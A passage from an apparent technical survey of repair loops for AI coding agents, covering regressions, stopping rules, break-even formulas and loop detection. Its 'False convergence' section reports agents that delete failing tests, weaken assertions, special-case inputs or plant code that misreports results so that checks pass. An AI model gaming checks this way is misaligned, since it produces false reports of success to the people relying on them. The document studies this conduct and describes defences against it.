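The agents mostly broke their own earlier work. Among the failed requests that Cuadron and Gupta classed as regressions, 1,251 broke at least one test that had been passing. In 1,111 of these (89%), the broken tests included some for an earlier request in the same series, and in 126 they came only from the original project. The agents could run the project's own tests but not the hidden ones, which may explain part of this difference. Later requests may also be more likely to touch recently written code. An AI model did the classification, and when two models labelled the same failures in a previous round, they agreed only 55% of the time. The test results don't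 depend on those labels.

In one case, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators, pieces of Python code that modify how a function behaves. It searched the project's history for anything it needed to preserve, found that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit", and concluded that no earlier behaviour needed protecting. It had written the decorators itself for request 8, and its redesign broke two of that request's tests. The reasoning would have been sensible if the history had been complete, but the requirements from request 8 existed only in a conversation that the agent no longer had.

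Hidden conflicts like this don't cause oscillation by themselves, because the agent sees no failing check that would lead it to reverse its edit. The damage usually stays in the code. Depending on the model, only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a series ever passed again.

Partial feedback brings some of the conflict back. In another experiment, an agent that failed a request was told only that verification had failed, and could make one repair. This raised the share of completed series by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, but it also raised the share with a regression by 3 to 9 points, because some repairs broke other things. In tests with two of the models, one round of feedback that named the failing tests achieved about as much as three rounds of the bare message.

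Requiring every old test to keep passing does not work either, because new requests sometimes legitimately change old behaviour. By the end of a series, the developers' later changes had overridden 24.5% of the tests for earlier requests, and Cuadron and Gupta stopped requiring those tests to pass. A harness that accepted an edit only if nothing regressed would have rejected such changes, and no agent could have satisfied both the new request and the outdated test.

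### Regressions when agents can run the tests

Visible tests don't prevent regressions either, although strong agents cause few of them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested four coding agents on 404 bugs that each required changes in at least two separate places. About a third of the bugs involved more than one file. The agents could run the project's tests. This table shows how many bugs each agent repaired and how often it left more tests failing than before.

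| Agent | Model | Bugs repaired | More tests failing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.8% | 1.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 87.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% | 11.3% |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 27.0% | 10.4% |

The last column understates regressions because it compares only the total number of failures. An agent that repairs three tests and breaks two others counts as having improved the code. A few patches caused many more failures, and the worst, from Qwen Code, left 543 more tests failing. Spreading the changes over several files made little difference, at least for the strongest agent, Claude Code, which repaired 93.0% of the bugs that involved different functions in one file and 92.2% of those that involved distant files.

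In a large project, running every test after each edit can take too long, so an agent has to choose which ones to run. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, describe a tool meant to help with that choice. It works out which tests exercise which source files in a Python project and saves the result as a text file the agent can search. They tested it on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B. For comparison, they also gave the model general instructions to write tests before code, without telling it which existing tests were relevant.

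| Help given to the agent | Passing tests that the agent broke | Patches that broke at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 26 of 86 |
| Test-first instructions | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 25 of 75 |
| Instructions and list of related tests | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) | 25 of 74 |

The list appears to have cut the number of broken tests by more than two thirds, but almost as many patches still broke at least one test. The total fell by 407, and two tasks account for 390 of that. In one, the number fell from 322 to 12. In the other, the agent without help broke all 80 tests, while the agent with the list submitted no patch. The poor result for the test-first instructions also comes mostly from four patches, which broke every test and account for 683 of the 799 failures. The list may help an agent avoid an occasional patch that breaks many tests, but the experiment is too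 small to show that the list makes regressions less common.

### False convergence

If a loop stops when every check passes, the agent can end it by changing or bypassing the checks. The result is false convergence, in which the loop meets its stopping condition but the code still does not do what the user asked for. The risk is greatest when the checks contradict each other, because no legitimate edit can then make them all pass.

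*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) describes two clear examples from a system of AI agents that wrote and repaired tests for a business application's screens. In one group of tests, a navigation test kept failing, and the agent deleted it at the seventh retry. The remaining tests passed, and the system reported the group as "COMPLETED" with a 100% pass rate. In another group, a test required a value to equal 5. The agent rewrote it to accept any value that JavaScript treats as true, which includes every number except zero.

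Seven of the ten groups appeared to converge, and without these two the figure drops to five. Lee doesn't show that either test was impossible to pass. Pop-ups and slow page loads also interfered with the navigation test, so the agent may have deleted a repairable test. The sample is small, and Lee alone classified the results.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, tested agents on tasks that they had deliberately made impossible. They took existing programming tasks and altered the tests so that these contradicted the written description of what the code should do. The prompt told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were flawed. Any agent that passed had therefore cheated. There were two versions of each task:

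- One-off: the researchers changed a single expected result, for example from `f(2) == 4` to `f(2) == 5`. Code can still pass if it treats that one input as a special case.
- Conflicting: they kept the original test and added the contradictory one. An ordinary function can't return both 4 and 5 for the same input. To pass, an agent has to edit the tests or use a trick, such as code that counts its calls and returns a different answer the second time.

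GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off versions of SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting versions, perhaps because special-casing a single input is easier than satisfying a direct contradiction. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting versions. Cheating was much rarer on short, self-contained problems, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off versions. The Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, while GPT-5 used a wider range of methods. These models date from 2025, so current models may cheat at different rates.

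The repair loop increased cheating. Agents could submit up to ten times and received the test failures after each attempt. Compared with a single submission, this raised the average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting versions from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail.

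Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating, but it also lowered success on the original tasks, because the agents could no longer see what they were breaking. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write code that special-cased the test inputs.

Cuadron and Gupta met the same problem in 2026 while building their benchmark. Each project needed a software environment in which every new test failed before the developers' matching change and passed after it. They had GPT-5.6 repair the environments that did not meet this condition, and it apparently fixed 167. An audit then found code in some environments that reported passing tests as failing, so that they seemed to fail before the developers' change. The researchers dropped 32 environments. The agent could interfere because the acceptance check ran inside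 the environment it was editing, so they moved the check to a separate environment.

An agent facing contradictory checks also needs a way to end the loop without cheating. In the main ImpossibleBench experiments, the harness kept returning test failures for a fixed number of turns, even though the prompt told agents to stop if the tests were flawed. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the run immediately by requesting human intervention. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's earlier o3 from 49% to 12%. The option did relatively little harm on the original tasks, whereas permission to stop made Gloaguen and colleagues' agents too passive. But it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so a harness can't rely on the agent to report every contradiction.

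## Stopping: when another revision helps and what makes a loop end

A harness needs its own stopping rule because agents don't reliably end hopeless runs. Most harnesses stop when the checks pass or after a fixed number of attempts, whichever comes first. Neither rule depends on whether the next revision is likely to help. Another revision may break a program the agent has already fixed, or may have almost no chance of working after ten failed attempts.

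### The break-even point

Suppose a harness holds many programs and can't tell which of them are correct. Let q be the share that are correct, α the repair rate and β the damage rate. If the agent revises every program once, it repairs a share α of the incorrect ones and breaks a share β of the correct ones. The share of correct programs therefore changes by

(1 − q)·α − q·β

This is positive if q is below α/(α + β) and negative if q is above it. For a single program, q is the probability that it is correct, given the information available to the harness.

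In the experiment on bug-fixing without tests, one pair of rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was α = 0.062 and β = 0.293, which puts the break-even point at 0.062/0.355, or about 17%. The table shows what one revision would do to 1,000 programs at these rates.

| Correct before | Repaired | Broken | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56 | 29 | 127 |
| 175 | 51 | 51 | 175 |
| 500 | 31 | 147 | 384 |
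| 900 | 6 | 264 | 642 |

At these rates, the agent should revise a program only if it is at least 83% likely to be wrong.

Repeated revision moves q towards the break-even point, α/(α + β). Each revision multiplies the distance between them by (1 − α − β), which is 0.645 here. If every program is correct at the start, the share of correct programs falls to 71%, 52%, 40% and 32% over the first four revisions, and continues towards 17%. If every program is wrong at the start, the share rises towards 17%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), derive the same kind of curve for a model's accuracy over several rounds of self-correction. The curve follows the earlier gain equation, with a gain of α + β, applied to a collection of programs. Individual programs keep switching between correct and wrong. At the break-even point, the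 success rate is steady because the agent repairs 51 programs and breaks 51 others at every revision.

The formula matters most when the checks are weak or missing. With perfect tests, q is 0 or 1, so the harness should continue while any test fails and stop when they all pass. If the tests are imperfect, passing them raises q, but not to 1. Suppose half of all programs are correct, and every correct program passes the tests, as do 10% of the incorrect ones. A program that passes is then 91% likely to be correct, and the harness should stop unless the repair rate is at least ten times the damage rate.

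All of this assumes that α and β are constant, meaning that they are the same for every program and at every revision.

### Self-correction on reasoning tasks

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), give the same threshold as a ratio for models that revise their own answers to reasoning questions. A model should revise only if α/β, its repair rate divided by its damage rate, is greater than q/(1 − q), where q is its current accuracy. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this requirement rises steeply with accuracy. At 75% accuracy, the repair rate must be more than three times the damage rate, and at 95%, more than 19 times. A model with 95% accuracy that breaks more than one in 19 of its correct answers will therefore lose accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one.

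This helps explain why revision can harm strong models. Liu and Meng tested revision on the mathematics problem sets GSM8K and MATH, and on StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. The other models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. A damage rate of about 0.5% separated the models that lost accuracy from those that did not. That threshold probably applies only where models are already accurate. By Liu and Meng's formula, a model that gets half its answers right benefits from revising whenever its repair rate exceeds its damage rate.

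Liu and Meng then tried to lower the damage rate with a prompt that tells the model to verify its answer first. GPT-4o-mini's damage rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A 2% damage rate can lower the score by at most about 2 points per revision, so the original loss must have built up over several revisions. The prompt made almost no difference to models with very low damage rates. Even a model that never breaks a correct answer can't improve its score unless it can repair wrong ones. Liu and Meng suspect that raising the repair rate requires training.

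The break-even point has been called a "stability threshold", but the process does not become unstable there in the control-engineering sense. With constant rates, accuracy settles at α/(α + β) whether it starts above or below that value, unless both rates are exactly 0 or both are exactly 1. The threshold only determines whether accuracy rises or falls toward that value.

Better information can raise the break-even accuracy. *AMTFV* (2026) describes a method that uses tools to verify mathematical answers, and reports a repair rate of 18.4% and a damage rate of 2.8%, compared with 9.4% and 3.7% for an earlier method, ProgCo. The break-even accuracy is therefore about 87% with the new method and 72% with ProgCo.

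Worse information can have the opposite effect. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems and then solved them again after seeing another model's solutions. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 wrong answers and spoiled 114 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral corrected 263 answers and spoiled 10, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. In another experiment, a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them with the standard prompt and 100 when the prompt also contained material from another model. A damage rate measured with one prompt can therefore be badly wrong for another, even with the same model and programs.

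### How the rates change during a run

The rates also change from one revision to the next. For example, Gao and colleagues forced Qwen2.5 7B to keep revising even when a program already worked. They ran each of 30 tasks five times, starting every run with a faulty program. This table shows the results when the model received a current, detailed test report before each revision.

| | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 |
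|---|---|---|---|
| Correct now | 82.0% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Correct now or earlier | 82.0% | 84.7% | 85.3% |

We can work out the two rates from these percentages. The first revision repaired 123 of the 150 faulty programs, a repair rate of 82%. The second repaired only 4 of the remaining 27 (15%) and broke 26 of the 123 correct ones (21%). If the repair rate had stayed at 82%, the second revision would have reduced the share of correct programs by less than 3 percentage points instead of 14.7.

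The type of feedback mattered too. When the model learned only whether the current code passed or failed, the first revision repaired fewer programs (70.0%), but the share of correct programs then held steady, at 70.0% and 72.0%. Repeated revision therefore doesn't always cause the damage shown in the table.

The repair rate falls partly because the easy repairs come first. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models the 164 HumanEval tasks, with up to four repair rounds after the first attempt. In each round, the model received its last program and the error message, and the loop stopped as soon as the tests passed. The following repair rates combine the results for all seven models.

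| Repair round | Programs still failing | Repaired | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 78 | 34% |
| 2 | 151 | 21 | 14% |
| 3 | 130 | 16 | 12% |
| 4 | 114 | 4 | 4% |

If the repair rate had stayed at 34%, about 43 programs would have remained unsolved after four rounds instead of 110. The models made about three revisions for each program they repaired in the first round and about 28 for each one in the fourth.

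Models may also become more likely to change correct answers. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models judge their own answers repeatedly, and found that they became less able to recognise the correct answers still in the loop. Selection may explain part of this too, because a correct answer stays in the loop only if the model has already judged it wrong.

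A harness should therefore not apply one estimate of the rates to a whole run. The formula is still exact for any single revision if α and β are the rates for that revision.

### Protecting a correct version

Of the 150 runs in which Gao and colleagues forced revisions, 24 produced a correct program but ended with an incorrect one. A harness can prevent this by stopping the run in time. The researchers compared several stopping rules on 900 recorded runs, including some with outdated, misleading or missing feedback.

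| Stop when | Runs that ended with an accepted program | Accepted programs that were wrong | Runs that ended with an accepted, correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declares the work done | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% |
| The model declares it done and the visible tests pass | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% |
| The model declares it done and a second set of tests passes | 77.8% | 0% | 77.8% |

The model nearly always declared its first revision finished. Requiring the tests to pass kept more of the faulty runs going, which prevented false endings and increased the number of correct ones. The zero in the last row is partly due to the experiment's design, because the second set of tests came from the same source as the hidden tests that determined correctness.

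A harness can also let the agent keep revising but refuse to replace a working version with a broken one. Gao and colleagues tested such a guard on 27 tasks. It accepted a revision only if the new program passed the second set of tests, and otherwise kept the last accepted version. Of the 135 runs that began with a correct program, 122 still had one after three revisions without the guard, and all 135 did with it. But the 13 losses came from only three tasks, so the difference was not statistically significant.

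With the guard, the number of successful repairs also fell, from 100 to 93 of the 135 runs that began with a faulty program. This may be because the guard rejects partial fixes, so a model that needs two edits has to make both in one revision. Before the experiment, the researchers set two conditions for success: the guard had to reduce the number of wrong programs that the harness accepted, and it must not lower correct completions by more than 5 percentage points. The guard met neither condition. Wrong completions fell from one to zero, too few to show an effect. Correct completions fell from 219 to 211 of 270, and the confidence interval included a loss of up to 8.5 points, beyond the 5-point limit.

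### How many attempts pay off

Many repair tools allow three or five attempts, usually without evidence for the number. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, tested these limits by letting existing tools make up to ten attempts. They used three inexpensive models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-4o mini, to write code, write tests and translate code between programming languages. The table shows the percentage by which each repair step increased the total number of completed tasks.

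| Tool | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Largest gain in steps 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic chat loop | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| INTERVENOR | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| CASCADE | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests not in first prompt | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
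| LDB | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Most of the gain came in the first three or four steps. In one version of OpenCodeInterpreter, the model saw the tests only after failing them, so its first draft was poor and its first value was huge. Within each tool, the three models' curves had similar shapes even when their success rates differed, so Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the loop's design matters more than the model. They did not repeat every run, and stronger models might behave differently.

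A limit of three steps would have been too low for the basic chat loop, because its fourth and fifth steps still added 12.7% and 5.9%, and the next five together added about 6%. For OpenCodeInterpreter with tests in the first prompt, one repair step produced almost all of the gain.

Arimbur's results are similar. On HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, the first two repair rounds provided 76% to 95% of the total gain, depending on the model and the task set. Later rounds occasionally helped. Llama 3.1 8B failed one task three times in a row with the same type of error and then solved it. On another task, Llama 4 Maverick's program first gave a wrong result, then failed on an undefined name, then gave wrong results again and finally timed out.

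The loops in both studies stopped as soon as the tests passed, so the success rate could only rise or stay level. Neither study can therefore show damage from extra attempts. Extra attempts in such a loop take time and money, and in Gao and colleagues' forced revisions they also broke correct code.

Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, found the same levelling-off with more capable models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They selected Python problems that a model had failed to repair in one attempt and gave the model up to five passes. In each pass, the model saw a failing test, wrote its own diagnosis and changed the code. Most successful repairs came in the first two passes. After that, the models kept making similar changes in the same places in the code.

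Jaiswal and colleagues argue that the unsolved problems were not harder and that the model's own reasoning had become the obstacle. But they offer no separate measure of difficulty, and a problem that a model has failed several times is probably harder for that model. They also found that letting the models reason for longer did not help. In many of those runs, the model used up its output allowance on reasoning before writing any code, so the result is weak evidence of what longer reasoning could achieve with a larger allowance.

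The same study suggests that it matters which version the agent continues from. The researchers first had models follow deliberately wrong instructions for several passes, then asked them to repair the resulting code by themselves. Recovery again levelled off within two passes, but at a much lower rate than from the original faulty programs. The comparison isn't exact because the two groups contained different problems, but it gives some reason to return to an earlier version after a series of bad edits.

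The right number of revisions depends on what the agent learns from each failure, so these results don't support a general limit of two or three. With a limit of two, GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed more than a third of Jiang and colleagues' exact-length writing tasks, where it could see from each new word count how far it still had to go. Without feedback of that kind, extra attempts help much less. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that when models revised their answers to reasoning questions up to five times, revisions after the first added almost no new information. The type of error matters for the same reason. In Arimbur's HumanEval runs, models repaired about 77% of undefined names, which the error message identifies, but only about 45% of wrong results.

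An agent that stops revising can still start the task again from scratch. Arimbur also compared five attempts in a repair loop with five independent attempts from scratch. Fresh attempts solved slightly more tasks for Llama 3.1 8B (79.9% against 76.8%), but repair did as well or better for three larger models. Repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens across the four models. The repair loop always used the model's most probable output and the fresh attempts used random sampling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the error messages. It also doesn't test a mixed strategy, such as two repairs followed by a fresh start.

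### A measure that guarantees an end

A limit on attempts ends every loop, but it doesn't measure progress. To prove that an ordinary loop will end, programmers find a whole number that falls on every pass and can't go below zero. A repair loop can use the number of failing tests. The harness runs the same tests after each edit, keeps the edit if fewer tests fail, and otherwise restores the previous version.

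If 12 tests fail at the start, the harness can accept at most 12 edits, because each accepted edit lowers the number of failing tests by at least one. The accepted versions also can't form a cycle, since returning to an earlier version would raise that number. In the `clean` example, `line` and `line.strip()` each fail one test, so the harness would reject a change from one to the other. It would accept only an edit that passes both tests, such as `line.rstrip()`.

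The guarantee depends on several details:

- The count must fall. If the harness also accepted edits that left it unchanged, the agent could alternate between `line` and `line.strip()` forever.
- The measure must fall in whole steps. A program's running time could drop by half a second, then a quarter, then an eighth, without the loop ever ending. The harness would have to require a minimum improvement.
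- The tests must stay the same. An agent that deletes a failing test also lowers the count.
- The harness must compare each result with the lowest count it has recorded. If it measures the old version again, a flaky test can raise the count and allow more edits than the guarantee permits.

Rejected edits don't lower the failure count, so they need a separate limit, or the agent could keep proposing bad ones forever. If the harness stops after three rejections in a row, a run that begins with 12 failures can last at most 36 revisions, with two rejections before each of 12 accepted edits. As with a failed search-and-replace edit, the harness should also report the reason for the rejection so that the agent doesn't propose the same edit again.

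More seriously, the rule blocks solutions that must temporarily increase the number of failures. If an agent changes the order of a function's arguments, any code that calls the function may fail until the agent updates it. The harness would reject this first step even if the overall plan was good. It can avoid this by letting the agent make several edits in a separate copy and counting failures only at the end, but the work in the copy then needs its own limit.

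Another solution is to track two numbers. Suppose an agent is replacing an old library that three files use, and the project has 12 tests. The harness could accept an edit if it reduces the number of files that use the old library, even if more tests fail. If that number stays the same, the harness would accept the edit only if fewer tests fail. This loop must also end, because there are only 52 possible pairs of values (0 to 3 files and 0 to 12 failures) and no accepted edit can return to an earlier pair. The harness can therefore accept at most 51 edits.

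The rule is also limited because the number of failing tests is an imperfect measure of progress. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) used a similar measure on programming problems from the website LeetCode. It counted an error as fixed only if the next version passed more tests, so a revision that completes most of a difficult fix may get no credit. Models had particular trouble with programs that exceeded the time limit, which often need a different algorithm. A harness that requires fewer failing tests after every edit would make such a redesign even harder, because the new algorithm may fail many tests until it is complete.

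### Loops without an effective limit

Some agent programs have no such guarantee, nor even a limit on attempts. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched for them in 6,549 public projects that use language model agents. Their scanner, IAL-Scan, examines a project's code without running it. It first translates the code into a common description of where the program calls a model, uses a tool, stores information or sets a limit. It needs this description because many agent frameworks create loops through settings and connections between components, with no explicit loop in the project's code.

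The scanner then looks for paths that loop back to their start and either repeatedly call a model or tool or keep adding to the stored history. Finally, it checks whether a limit covers the whole path. A condition such as "continue while the model requests a tool" does not count as a limit, because the model might request tools forever.

The scanner produced 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 discarded those that looked harmless, leaving 74. The researchers confirmed 68 of these (91.9%), spread across 47 projects. In the other six, a limit existed but was hard to find in the code. In two repeat runs, GPT-5.5 kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases. The researchers also found seven loops that the scanner had missed, so the true number is higher, but they don't estimate it.

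The most common problem, with 17 cases, was unlimited retries after an error. Another 16 cases involved repeated tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. In one example, a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA added the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tried again whenever the model returned neither text nor a tool request. If the model kept returning nothing, the program would keep calling it with an ever longer prompt.

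Only 0.7% of the projects contained a confirmed case of a loop that could run without end. Hou and colleagues did not measure how often these loops actually did so. They also excluded agents that make no progress but eventually reach a limit, as happens in most of the repair loops described so far.

A system with a limit can still run forever if the limit doesn't cover every loop. Hou and colleagues give the example of an agent that has a maximum number of turns but runs inside a larger loop, which evaluates its work and can restart it indefinitely. They recommend that frameworks set default limits covering the whole path, and that developers also limit retries, running time and the size of the stored history.

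Lee's system for writing and repairing tests shows how much work an outer loop can waste. Three of its ten groups of tests did not converge. Two of these have no recorded repair attempts, so they provide little evidence about looping. The third accounts for 113 of the 300 reports the system produced over 126 days. In that group, a planning agent kept proposing plausible tests, but the harness could never extract code from the coding agent's responses, so no test ran. The harness capped retries at 16, but nothing prevented the system from starting the same failing process again.

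Lee recommends a limit of six or seven retries, because no group that converged needed more than seven. The group that needed seven converged only because the agent deleted a failing test, and the maximum without that group is six. The limit is a weak basis for other systems, because Lee chose it after seeing the results of only ten groups. A lower retry limit also would not have fixed the third group, since the system could still have restarted 113 times. Lee also recommends checking that each agent has produced something the next one can use. In this case, checking for a runnable test file, and calling a person if there was none, could have ended the process at the first report.

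## Detecting loops and counting how often they occur

A limit on attempts ends a loop only after the agent has used them all. A loop detector can end it sooner by checking the trajectory for signs that the agent is stuck. Developers who build detectors and researchers who measure how common loops are must first define what counts as stuck. Published rates range from under 4% to 75%, largely because researchers define it differently.

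### Rules that compare actions

OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has a loop detector that is on by default. It examines everything since the user's last message and can halt the run when it finds one of five patterns.

| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The same action gives the same result | 4 times |
| The same action gives an error | 3 times |
| The agent sends messages without making progress (a "monologue") | 3 messages in a row |
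| Two pairs of action and result alternate | 6 cycles |
| The history overflows the model's input limit | repeatedly |

The detector ignores superficial differences such as timestamps, but it compares the thought that accompanies each action. An agent could therefore open the same file four times without triggering the detector if it worded its reason differently each time.

The rule for alternation also misses some cases where an agent alternates between two edits. Suppose an agent keeps switching `clean` between `line` and `line.strip()`, and runs the tests as a separate action after each edit. The loop contains four different pairs of action and result (two edits and two test runs), so it doesn't fit the rule's pattern of two alternating pairs. It would fit if the harness ran the tests itself and returned the results with each edit.

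*Doom-Loop Detection* describes an opt-in detector from OpenRouter, a service that connects programs to many companies' models. The detector counts how often a model sends the same request to the same tool after seeing the result. Five identical requests in a single turn count as one. A different request to that tool resets the count, but using other tools in between does not. With the recommended settings, the harness records the problem at a count of two, refuses the request at three and ends the run at six. Developers can also have the harness send the agent a warning or give the next turn to a stronger model. OpenRouter cautions against refusing requests without ending the run, because the model could then retry the same request forever.

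The main difference is that OpenHands compares both actions and results, while OpenRouter compares only requests. In a repair loop, an agent with a dedicated test tool sends it the same request after every edit. OpenRouter's count therefore keeps rising even if the results show steady progress, and after a few revisions the harness would refuse to run the tests. Developers can avoid this by exempting the test tool. If the agent instead edits and tests through one general command-line tool, each edit resets the count.

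### A missed loop and a false alarm

Exact matching misses an agent that keeps making the same wrong fix under new variable names, as in this invented log:

```
1  edit: return line.strip()                       test_indent FAILED
2  edit: text = line.strip(); return text          test_indent FAILED
3  edit: result = line.strip(); return result      test_indent FAILED
4  edit: cleaned = line.strip(); return cleaned    test_indent FAILED
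```

All four versions behave identically, but no edit repeats an earlier one. Comparing only test results would catch this loop, but it can also mistake new code for old. A compromise is to ignore only differences that don't matter. OpenRouter lets developers choose which parts of a request to compare, so that "Cats" and " cats " count as the same web search. *CANDID* (2026), which describes an agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing, treats clicks at nearly the same point as the same action.

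The opposite mistake is easy to make when an agent is waiting for a slow build:

```
1  check build    still running
2  check build    still running
3  check build    still running
4  check build    still running
5  check build    build succeeded
```

OpenHands' first rule would match at the fourth line, even though waiting is the agent's best option. If the status message included the elapsed time, the results would differ and the rule wouldn't match. OpenRouter gives a tool that checks a job's status as its example of a tool to exempt. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), which defines faults in how coding agents work, likewise exempts test reruns, commands whose output varies over time, and deliberate batch processing.

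A written list of exemptions can't cover every case, so some detectors add a second check. In *CANDID*, a rule that takes little compute first looks for repetition. If it finds any, the harness gives the agent's own model the task, the current screen and the recent actions, and asks whether the agent is really in a loop. The harness blocks the repeated actions only if the model classifies the behavior as a loop or recommends a change of strategy. During recovery, the harness also prevents the agent from declaring the task finished, since the agent could otherwise use that to escape the loop.

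### Loops in everyday use at Meta

In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents got stuck in ordinary work at Meta, where thousands of developers use an AI coding assistant. They define a loop as a cycle of repetitive actions or reasoning with little or no progress. Signs include three or more similar tool calls in a row, repeated edits to the same file, and long reasoning that produces no result. A language model applied this definition, so the method could catch loops that exact matching would miss.

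The model found loops in 2,232 (5.21%) of 42,807 trajectories from five weeks of use. Loops were the least common of the four problems it looked for. Agents failed to follow instructions in 15.95% of trajectories, had repeated tool failures in 14.02% and made changes nobody had requested in 6.62%. The tool failures include agents that kept sending invalid requests without correcting them, which OpenHands would treat as a repeated error. Meta's loop rate could therefore have been much higher if its definition of a loop had included these cases.

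The rate was 2.18% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.59% for the larger Claude Opus 4.5. That difference is statistically significant, but developers may have given Opus harder tasks. Both rates are well below the 5.21% in the five-week sample, presumably because that sample also included other models.

Nanda and colleagues tried several models as the classifier and required at least 80% precision, meaning at least four in five flagged trajectories had to contain the problem. Claude Sonnet 4, prompted with examples from developers' complaints, did best. At exactly 80% precision, the real loops among the 5.21% of trajectories flagged would make up about 4.2% of all trajectories. Precision doesn't measure missed loops, so the true rate could also be above 5.21%.

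The researchers then built a system, Wink, that reviews the trajectory every few steps while the agent continues working. When it detects a problem, it adds a hint, hidden from the developer, to the agent's prompt. If the agent keeps rereading an unchanged file, for example, the hint is to use the copy already in its history. Another language model judged from the next 15 steps whether the agent had recovered. The table shows the results, with loops included under "reasoning problems".

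| Problem | Runs with one hint | Recovered | Runs with several hints | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems | 963 | 94.3% | 2,414 | 73.8% |
| All problems | 5,194 | 90.9% | 5,360 | 79.1% |

The paper's summary gives the 90% recovery rate for runs with one hint. But a run is more likely to need only one hint if the first one works, so this group is partly selected for success. Runs with several hints had 71% of the reasoning problems. Across both groups, agents recovered from 79.6% of the problems.

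A language model judged both the loops and the recoveries. People checked its recovery verdicts in tens of trajectories and found that about 86% of the recoveries it reported were real. Even a real recovery may not be due to the hint, because some agents had recovered before a late hint arrived.

A separate experiment gives a better estimate of the effect. Wink monitored two groups of runs but gave hints in only one. It found a problem in 18.61% of checks in the group without hints and 15.14% in the group with them, a reduction of about a fifth. These figures cover all the problems, not just loops. The result is also less certain than the reported p-value (0.00003) suggests, because the 8,032 checks came from only 1,470 trajectories, and checks of the same trajectory aren't independent.

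Finally, the researchers switched Wink on for half of the live traffic for 15 days. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. Sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens, and developers stepped in 4.2% less often. Running time fell by 4.3%, but this change was not significant. The test did not measure how often agents looped, so it supports the system as a whole but does not show that Wink reduced loops.

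### Why the published rates differ

Benchmark studies often count loops only among failed runs. In *RepoLaunch*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) classified the failures of several coding agents that used models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work on recent software issues. Fewer than 4% of the failures were loops in which the agent repeatedly made an edit and got an error. The researchers compare this with 23.4% for GPT-4 in the 2024 paper that introduced SWE-agent, an early coding agent.

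Models have probably become better at avoiding such loops, but the two figures come from different tasks and different sets of failure categories. In the newer study, GPT-5.2 did most of the sorting, and the researchers report that its results differed from human labelling by no more than 20%. If they mean percentage points, that is a wide margin for a category that contains less than 4% of the failures. Another 5.41% of the failures fell under "max step reached", and some of those agents may have been looping too.

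*DeLoop* counts a single repeated call with an identical result as a loop. By that definition, how often an agent loops depends on the harness as well as the model. Qwen3 8B looped in 29.0% of runs on CodeGym, a set of programming problems that agents solve through tool calls, but in 57.3% when the harness replaced older history with a summary to save space. For Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, summarizing raised the rate from 34.0% to 47.1%.

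To find out why, *DeLoop* removed only the record of the agent's last tool call and its result. Qwen3 8B then repeated the call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was present. Jiang and colleagues found that deleting the history helped some models stop repeating themselves, but those models could still see the latest draft and its feedback. In *DeLoop*, the deletion removed the information that made another call unnecessary.

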